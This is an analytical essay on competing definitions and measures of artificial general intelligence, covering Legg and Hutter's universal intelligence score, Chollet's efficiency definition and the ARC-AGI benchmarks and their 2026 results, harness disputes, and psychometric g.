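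Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed a certain list of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern and accept that tests can detect only some patterns. The same argument counts against defining AGI by a list of benchmarks, because a developer can build a system to pass the list. But a definition that nobody can apply exactly is of little use for settling a bet or a contract.

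One of the two main ways researchers have tried to approximate the ideal is the C-test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published in 1998. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version that also counts running time and is therefore computable. People or machines taking the test complete letter sequences of graded complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test is passive, because the person or machine never has to try something out to see what happens.

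Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, kept the interaction between agent and environment. They generated programs at random in a minimal language with eight instructions, plus one they added for random events, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling replaces the weights and a plain average of the rewards is enough. They discarded programs that ran for too long. On trials of 100,000 steps, an agent that acted at random scored zero, an approximation of AIXI scored highest, and four simpler learners scored in between, in the order Legg and Veness had expected. On shorter trials, the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly.

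The agents ranked in the expected order, which is reassuring, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that no such result can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The agents were also very simple by 2026 standards, and no humans took part.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness give the example of Lisp, a language built around lists. Environments with a list-like structure have short programs in Lisp, so they would get large weights. Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would favour other environments. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore relative to a reference machine, a particular computer that can run any program.

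The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes, but it can greatly change an environment's weight. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so switching machines increases complexity by at most the translator's length. If the translator is 100 bits long, the complexity of a large file can rise by at most 100 bits, which is negligible. But a 100-bit increase in an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2¹⁰⁰, and this reduction is largest in absolute terms for the environments with the shortest programs, because they have the largest weights.

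Take a case with only two environments. Agent A earns 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9. On one reference machine the shortest programs are 1 and 3 bits long, which gives weights of 1/2 and 1/8:

A: 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.425

B: 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2125

On another machine the lengths are the other way round:

A: 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.2

B: 1/8 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.475

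A scores twice as high as B on the first machine but less than half as high on the second, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this in 2007 but expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the difference can be. They imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

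Conversely, for any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while an agent acts as the chosen agent would, and withholds all reward after the first deviation. Even an agent that does nothing can get an almost perfect score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

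One can object that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine would still admit some of them. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine rigged to hold AIXI to a policy, for as long as the policy's expected future reward is more than 1% of the maximum, needs at most seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine and the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. The proposal also doesn't specify which machine is the standard.

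As a more practical remedy, Legg and Veness suggest letting agents train before the test on sample environments, where AIXI could learn about such traps. They also consider a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge gets a weight close to its real frequency. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the tasks to those of current and future human interest. The last two ideas are sensible, but someone then has to decide which tasks matter and by how much, as Anthony did in choosing four tests for Metaculus.

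### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics argue that a general measure of intelligence is impossible for a deeper reason, the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search algorithms in 1997. Take a finite set X of possible solutions and a finite set Y of possible values, and let a function f give each solution a value. An algorithm examines solutions one at a time, never the same one twice, and sees each value before choosing the next solution. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of steps m, and any sequence d of m values,

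Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every function f from X to Y

where P is the probability that the algorithm sees exactly that sequence of values. If all functions count equally, then, every algorithm does equally well on average, whichever way one judges performance from the values seen.

For example, suppose a player may open one of two closed boxes, each of which contains either a prize or nothing. One player always opens the left box and another always opens the right, so each finds a prize in two of the four possible arrangements. But if "prize on the left only" has a probability of 1/2 and the other three arrangements have 1/6 each, the first player wins with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

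The players can still tie when the arrangements have unequal probabilities. If "left only" and "right only" were equally likely, they would tie whatever the probabilities of the other two. The tie depends on whether shuffling the boxes changes an arrangement's weight. Weights based on complexity usually do change, because shuffling a regular pattern tends to produce an irregular one, which takes a longer program to describe.

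Legg and Hutter are therefore right to answer their critics that the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to their score, because they don't weight all environments equally. They leave open whether some other theorem limits how well computable agents can do. No Free Lunch still shows that one can't rank agents without assuming that some tasks matter more than others. Legg and Hutter assume that simple tasks matter more, and what counts as simple depends on the reference machine.

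### Whether humans are general

In December 2025 the theorem came up in a public quarrel between two of the best-known people in AI. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess, which people play poorly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his view that people still seem general to themselves because they judge by the problems they can imagine, and many problems are beyond their imagination.

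Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise somewhat, as No Free Lunch suggests, but argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered human brains and today's large AI models approximations of such a system. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* reports that LeCun then narrowed his complaint to the use of "general" to mean "human-level".

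LeCun and three co-authors gave a longer answer in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, which they doubt, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

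Neither argument separates humans from other systems very well. The eight-instruction language that Legg and Veness used can also express anything computable, given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. Being able to run any program is different from being able to learn which program a situation requires. The appeal to all possible problems has the opposite flaw, because no system could solve them all. A panel of 300 switches, for example, has 2³⁰⁰ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost all possible rules that answer yes or no to each setting have no pattern, so following one means storing a separate answer for every setting. No brain or computer could do that, so failing at it doesn't make humans specialised in any informative sense.

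A more useful comparison would cover problems that have some pattern to learn, and there is a little evidence of this kind. Legg and Veness describe experiments in which Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a basic learning algorithm in small artificial environments with three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the algorithm, which only kept a table of what had worked. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random structure of these environments suited algorithms better than people. If they are right, how general humans appear depends a good deal on which patterns the tester chooses.

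### Goldfeder and colleagues' three criteria

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible (the goal must be possible in theory), internally consistent (a definition of general intelligence must describe something general) and assessable (there must be a clear way to measure progress). They judge that all the leading definitions fail. They find the definitions of Hassabis (nearly any cognitive task that humans can do), François Chollet (efficiency in acquiring new skills) and Hendrycks and colleagues (the versatility of a well-educated adult) inconsistent because their scope is limited. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because its scope is unlimited. OpenAI's definition appears twice in their list of verdicts, once as inconsistent, where they attribute it to a different paper, and once as impossible to assess. They do say that some definitions fail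 in more than one way.

Almost no definition can meet these criteria, because one that limits the tasks isn't really general and one that doesn't is impossible to satisfy. But in ordinary use "general" seldom means "covering everything", which makes this result less important. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of complaints but doesn't perform brain surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, since people who believe that humans are general will aim too narrowly, at imitating humans. This is a fair warning about research priorities, but it doesn't make the other definitions contradictory.

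Their case against Legg and Hutter is weaker still. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which doesn't apply, and add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But the weights add up to a finite total, so a finite list of environments accounts for 99% of it, and an agent can neglect the rest and lose little of its score. Leike and Hutter also proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the top score by storing what AIXI would do in the first steps. Nobody could compile such a table in practice, and Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains. But Legg and Hutter were proposing a scale, not a target, and a scale can be useful even if its end can't be reached, just as physicists use kelvins although no laboratory can reach absolute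 zero.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task that humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, since a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do neither as well as a system built for one of them. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and studies in which training on several tasks at once made a model worse at some of them. This is plausible for any single task if cost doesn't matter, but it is less clear that breadth is a handicap overall. The recent results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws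 in Linux, both from OpenAI, which builds general-purpose models.

SAI also has trouble meeting Goldfeder and colleagues' own criteria. It excludes useless tasks outside the human range, but they leave "utility" undefined and say that economic value or social agreement might serve. Comparing speed also requires a rule for combining results across tasks, just as comparing performance does. Suppose one system learns two skills in 1 hour and 50 hours, and another takes 10 hours for each. The second is faster by the ordinary average (10 hours against 25.5), but the first is faster by the geometric mean, the square root of the two times' product (about 7 hours against 10). Goldfeder and colleagues complain that judging performance requires an ever-growing set of tasks, but judging adaptability requires one too.

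### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose nearly the reverse, keeping generality and giving up intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence. Generality means that a system should do well across many tasks, stability that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and realism that an inner property called intelligence explains the scores. They defend only generality. As evidence, they show that language models' results on the ARC-AGI tests don't match their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. The mismatch is suggestive, but it can't show which test is at fault, and popularity with voters is an odd standard for ability.

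Their first definition of generality is a model's average performance over tasks drawn from some distribution Q. Legg and Hutter's score has the same form, with complexity weights in place of Q. Both have the same problem, because changing Q can reverse a ranking, as can changing the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's score.

An average also doesn't show the pattern of an agent's successes. Dhar and colleagues therefore use Hernández-Orallo and others' 2021 method, which plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The curve gives two measures, capability and generality. Capability is the area under the curve, so it rises as the agent succeeds at more tasks or harder ones. Generality depends on how evenly the agent's successes cover the tasks up to its level. An agent can be general without being very capable, like a child who can do most easy tasks but no hard ones.

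Dhar and colleagues calculate generality as 1/S, where S measures how widely an agent's successes are scattered across the difficulty scale:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. The table applies the formula to three invented machines. Difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and at each difficulty half the tasks involve language and half involve images. The last column gives an alternative, which takes the difficulty at which a machine stops succeeding at each kind of task and computes the standard deviation of those difficulties.

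| Machine | Tasks it passes | Capability | 1/S | Variation in stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | all up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0.31 | 0 |
| D | all language tasks, no image tasks | 5 | 0.15 | 5 |
| E | all tasks | 10 | 0.11 | 0 |

C and D have the same average score, and the formula correctly rates C as more general than D, whose profile is jagged. But it rates E, which never fails, as the least general of the three, because E's successes cover the whole scale. The alternative in the last column avoids this problem. It gives C and E a variation of zero, since each performs equally well on both kinds of task, and counts only D as uneven. It also separates generality from capability better, because a machine doesn't lose generality by becoming more capable.

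Either version needs a scale of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources a task requires, which depend on who or what is doing it. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers takes a person far more effort than a computer, while robots have long struggled to walk across a cluttered room, which people do easily. A scale based on human effort will tend to make people look general and machines uneven, and one based on machine effort may do the opposite. Legg and Hutter suggest calling a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. This definition doesn't depend on human effort, but the complexity of a solution again depends on the reference machine.

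## Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests: learning new tasks

Legg and Hutter's score depends on how well an agent performs, with no deduction for prior knowledge or training. François Chollet, who then worked on AI at Google, thought that most tests of machine intelligence had this fault. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a machine skill at any fixed task by building in the knowledge it requires, or by supplying so much training data that hardly any situation is new to it. A chess program's rating then reflects the work that went into the program and is a poor guide to how it would handle anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

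### The definition in simplified form

Suppose two students get the same mark in a Portuguese exam. One grew up in Lisbon and the other began learning a month ago. Their skill is equal, but most people would consider the second student the better learner, and would be a little less impressed on hearing that she already spoke Spanish. Chollet's formula adjusts for both practice and head starts. Without his weights for different tasks and his average over possible courses of training, it comes to

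intelligence = the average of G / (P + E) over a range of tasks

where a task counts only if the system learns to do it to a set standard.

- P (priors) is the share of the solution that the system had before it began to learn the task.
- E (experience) is the relevant information that it takes in while learning, on the same scale.
- G (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the solution that is missing from the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

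Suppose two machines, each with P = 0.2, end up equally good at one kind of puzzle. The first sees only three examples, so E = 0.2, and it still has a lot to work out, so G = 0.6. Its result is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The second practises on a million similar puzzles, so E = 0.8, and the final test contains almost nothing new, so G = 0.05. Its result is 0.05 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.05. By this formula, the first machine is thirty times as intelligent on the task, although their test scores are the same.

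Chollet measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, and they depend on the reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. He also ties the range of tasks to what humans can do, so his measure is relative to people, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. The doubt is reasonable, since a seventy-year-old judge may learn a new card game more slowly than a teenager and still show far more intelligence in court. Chollet would call the judge's ability a skill, produced by earlier intelligence. This usage is consistent, but it covers only part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

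### A small grid puzzle

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each digit stands for a colour and 0 is black:

```
             input          output

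Example 1    3 3 0 0 0      5 5 0 0 0
             3 3 0 0 0      5 5 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0 5      0 0 0 0 0

Example 2    2 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 4 4      0 0 0 2 2
             0 0 0 4 4      0 0 0 2 2

Test         0 0 0 0 8      ?
             6 6 6 0 0
             0 6 0 0 0
```

A rule that fits both examples is that the larger object takes the colour of the smaller one, which disappears. The answer to the test is therefore an empty top row with the T-shape below it in colour 8. The first example also fits two other rules, but the second example rules them out. One is that colour 3 turns into 5 and colour 5 turns black, but the second example contains neither colour. The other is that the upper object survives and takes the colour of the lower one, but in the second example the lower object survives.

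A solver who concluded that two-by-two squares change colour would be stuck, because the test contains no such square. To get the answer, the solver has to see the T as a single object and compare its size with the other object's. The examples don't define what an object is, so the solver has to know that already.

### Core knowledge

Chollet wanted people and machines to start with the same knowledge, so he designed the tasks to require only knowledge that every person has. He took his list of this knowledge from developmental psychology. In the 2007 paper *Core knowledge*, Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler argued that humans begin life with separate systems for representing objects, the actions of agents, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners.

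Infants can't report what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, towards a box hidden behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped at the box. The researchers concluded that infants expect a hidden object to go on existing and to block other objects. Some critics think simpler preferences, such as a liking for more movement, explain such results, and psychologists still disagree about how much of core knowledge is innate.

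The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest test, has its own list. It assumes that solvers know that objects hold together and persist, understand symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, have an intuitive grasp of physics, and recognise that some things pursue goals. It excludes letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go". The physics includes gravity and momentum, which goes a little beyond what the infant research supports. In experiments that Spelke and colleagues published in 1992, four-month-olds expected hidden objects to move on continuous paths, but didn't seem to expect a falling object to keep falling until it landed on something.

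The format of the tests also draws on knowledge beyond core knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with levels, an undo button and sometimes a limited number of lives, and adults who have played video games know how to use these. Human testers therefore start with more than core knowledge, and so do models trained on much of the internet. A plain score could stand in for efficiency if priors (P) and experience (E) were the same for everyone, but the designers have only roughly equalized them.

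### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A score on ARC-AGI-1 is the share of tasks that a solver gets exactly right, with no correction for priors or experience. It therefore measures intelligence in Chollet's sense only if nobody has trained specifically for the test.

The test stayed hard for years. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and four years later the best competition score was 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first test in March 2026. The models that passed it reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, but it used a very large amount of computing, and OpenAI had trained that version on some of the benchmark's public tasks. These results are fairly good evidence that the test measured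 something other than how much text a model had trained on, because training on more text hardly improved scores on it, though it helped with most other benchmarks of those years.

But narrow training can also produce a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company's researchers trained from scratch on ARC tasks alone. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's definition requires an average over a range of tasks, and this model was trained on only one kind of puzzle, though one could call its learning efficient because it saw far less data than a large language model does.

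The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presents it as a way to distinguish more finely between systems at higher levels of reasoning. The new test keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to find. A task may involve several steps, or a rule that depends on context. In the puzzle above, for example, the larger object might change colour only if the smaller one lay above it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 300 seconds on average to solve a task in this test, compared with 30 seconds in the first.

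At the launch, language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and publicly available reasoning systems scored in single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Smaller systems followed in the foundation's 2026 competition, which requires entries to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% mark for the grand prize and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Competitors design their entries for these puzzles, so the scores show progress in methods more than they show general intelligence.

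Large general-purpose models may also have been prepared for the puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning the benchmark or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. This doesn't show that the model knew the answers, and the tasks in the official test were hidden. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle may contain little that is new to the model. In terms of the formula, E rises and G falls while the score goes up.

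### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third test on 25 March 2026. This test replaces still puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

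Efficiency enters the score directly, as the number of actions that a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level,

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. A machine that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and needs twice as many actions on the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 75% for the game.

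The scoring counts only actions that affect the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this rule does not penalize reasoning, however long it takes and however much computing it uses. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, which is one part of Chollet's definition. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 acknowledge that they considered data, time, computing and risk before choosing the number of actions to represent them all.

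### The human baselines

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. This is true of the people tested as a group, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The foundation designs every version of the test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, it tested 400 people on 1,417 tasks and kept the tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts.

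For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but a game that eight of ten people failed could still count as easy for humans. Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90% on the test, but the rule for including games doesn't guarantee that.

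For the number of human actions in the formula, the April version of the technical paper uses the median among people who finished the level, excluding those who gave up. "Human level" on this test is therefore the pace of an ordinary successful player, who may be well above the average person. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, which is a harder standard.

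### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In May the foundation published an analysis of 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often identified an action's effect but not its purpose. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as if it were like *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Prior knowledge made the models worse at learning in these cases, which was the weakness the designers had hoped to expose.

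It lasted a few more months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. The ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored its 62.7% and 99.9% in September.

ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the harness that gave the higher score, used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The easier baseline is unlikely to explain so large a margin. The foundation had expected humans to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and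 which moves should come next.

Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas a human tester cost about $13 a game plus the bonus. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". On these games, Astra meets the efficiency condition if efficiency means the number of actions taken, but not if it means money spent.

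The foundation had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position after Astra's result. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people face.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the harness

Astra's two main scores differ because the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action, while a second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps it. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, so most of the improvement probably came from how the harness handled earlier turns.

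The foundation's position on this changed during the year. *ARC-AGI-3* announced that official scores would use no harness beyond a common system prompt, because a future AGI should not need outside help designed for the task. The foundation's evidence for this policy included a Duke University harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The harness's designers had built in knowledge of some games, and that knowledge didn't carry over to the rest.

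OpenAI objected in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% instead of 7.8% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if the settings and the cost were reported (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation now publishes scores from both harnesses.

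Chollet's distinction follows from his definition. If a programmer builds knowledge of the games into a harness, that knowledge is a prior, so it belongs in P and should lower the result for a given score. A general memory contains nothing about any particular game. People also keep their memories during the test, and a test-taker who forgot after every move why she had made it would do badly, but that wouldn't show that she couldn't learn. It therefore makes sense to count such a memory as part of the system. Google DeepMind's proposal also tests whole systems.

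The standard harness still has some merit because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because deciding what is worth writing down is part of learning. The choice of harness also affects which model scores best. The figures below are from Faisal, ARC Prize and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
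| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by almost 11 points in the first column but trails both OpenAI models in the second. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

Perception is a related difficulty. People see a picture, while a model may receive the same screen as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the test. The foundation had rejected perception as the limiting factor because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process its observations with code, which may have helped it perceive the screen as well as plan. If perception matters that much, some of the low scores in the spring reflected how the models read grids rather than how fast they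 learned.

### New tasks stop being new

AI systems took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, at most sixteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3. Each test was a sample of unfamiliar tasks, which became more familiar once entrants in a million-dollar competition and the largest AI companies were working on them.

The samples were also narrower than they looked. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on the first test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. Harnesses may account for some of the drop. Still, if the first two tests had measured a general ability to learn new tasks, models that did well on them should have done better on the third. Aguilera Briones warns that this approach to defining AGI may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The scores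 of these smaller models support the warning, although Astra's success on all three tests suggests that the largest models have a broader ability.

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation don't claim that any one test marks the arrival of AGI. The foundation describes AGI as the point at which people can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target", which sounds as if the standard changes whenever a machine meets it. The foundation would probably reply that the condition has stayed the same and only the evidence has changed.

 

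That reply is sound as far as it goes. A single counterexample can refute the claim that no such task exists, but no number of passed tests can prove it. Each ARC test was a counterexample until a system passed it. When Astra passed the third, one reason for denying that it was an AGI disappeared, but the foundation could still consistently decline to call it one.

Nobody has said how long test designers must search for a new counterexample before concluding that none exists. If they don't find one, they may simply not have thought of it yet. The definition can therefore guide research, but it can't settle a contract or a bet. It also gives test designers a lot of influence. The ARC Prize Foundation takes donations from five AI companies and has set up an independent academic panel to audit how it verifies scores.

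The foundation's two descriptions of AGI are not quite equivalent. A machine that matched people at everything they find easy would meet the first description, even if it needed ten times as much practice as a person to become a good surgeon. It would fail the second, because it would not acquire every human skill as efficiently as people do. Conversely, a machine with one blind spot, a single task that people find easy and it finds hard, would fail the first description however quickly it learned everything else. People have blind spots too, such as multiplying 50-digit numbers, but the foundation doesn't take these to show that human intelligence isn't general.

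The standard of "easy for humans" may change from one version of the test to the next. The first test took people half a minute per task, while the third allows games that most of its testers failed. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require solvers to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The standard will stay the same if ordinary people can solve the new tasks in a short session. If only unusually inventive people can, the foundation will have changed the reference group, and a machine could fail the test even though it learns as well as most humans do.

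## The g factor: general intelligence as a pattern of correlations

The definitions considered so far concern what a single machine can do or learn. Psychologists who measure intelligence, however, have for more than a century used "general intelligence" to mean a pattern in the scores of many people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Several researchers have recently looked for the same pattern in AI models' benchmark scores.

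### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with how well they could tell musical notes apart. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the rest. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, memory, reasoning and speed. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together.

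Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, lay behind all the scores. To see how researchers extract such a quantity, take three tests and suppose that every pair correlates at 0.5:

| | Vocabulary | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1 (variance measures how much people differ), which makes the total variance 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, provided that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the sum, which mathematicians call the first eigenvalue of the table, is

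λ₁ = 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2

The first component therefore accounts for 2/3, or 67%, of the total variance. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each.

For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.5 give 54%, although they are as closely related as the three above. Three tests with no relation at all still give 33%, because the first component's share can't be lower than 1/k.

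Factor analysis, a related method, separates what a test shares with the others from what is specific to it. In the example, a single factor accounts for 50% of the total variance and 100% of the shared variance, so 67%, 50% and 100% all describe the same table. Studies of AI models report all three kinds of figure, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Why a single machine has no g

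Correlations between tests describe how the members of a group differ, so they cannot be calculated from a single machine's scores.

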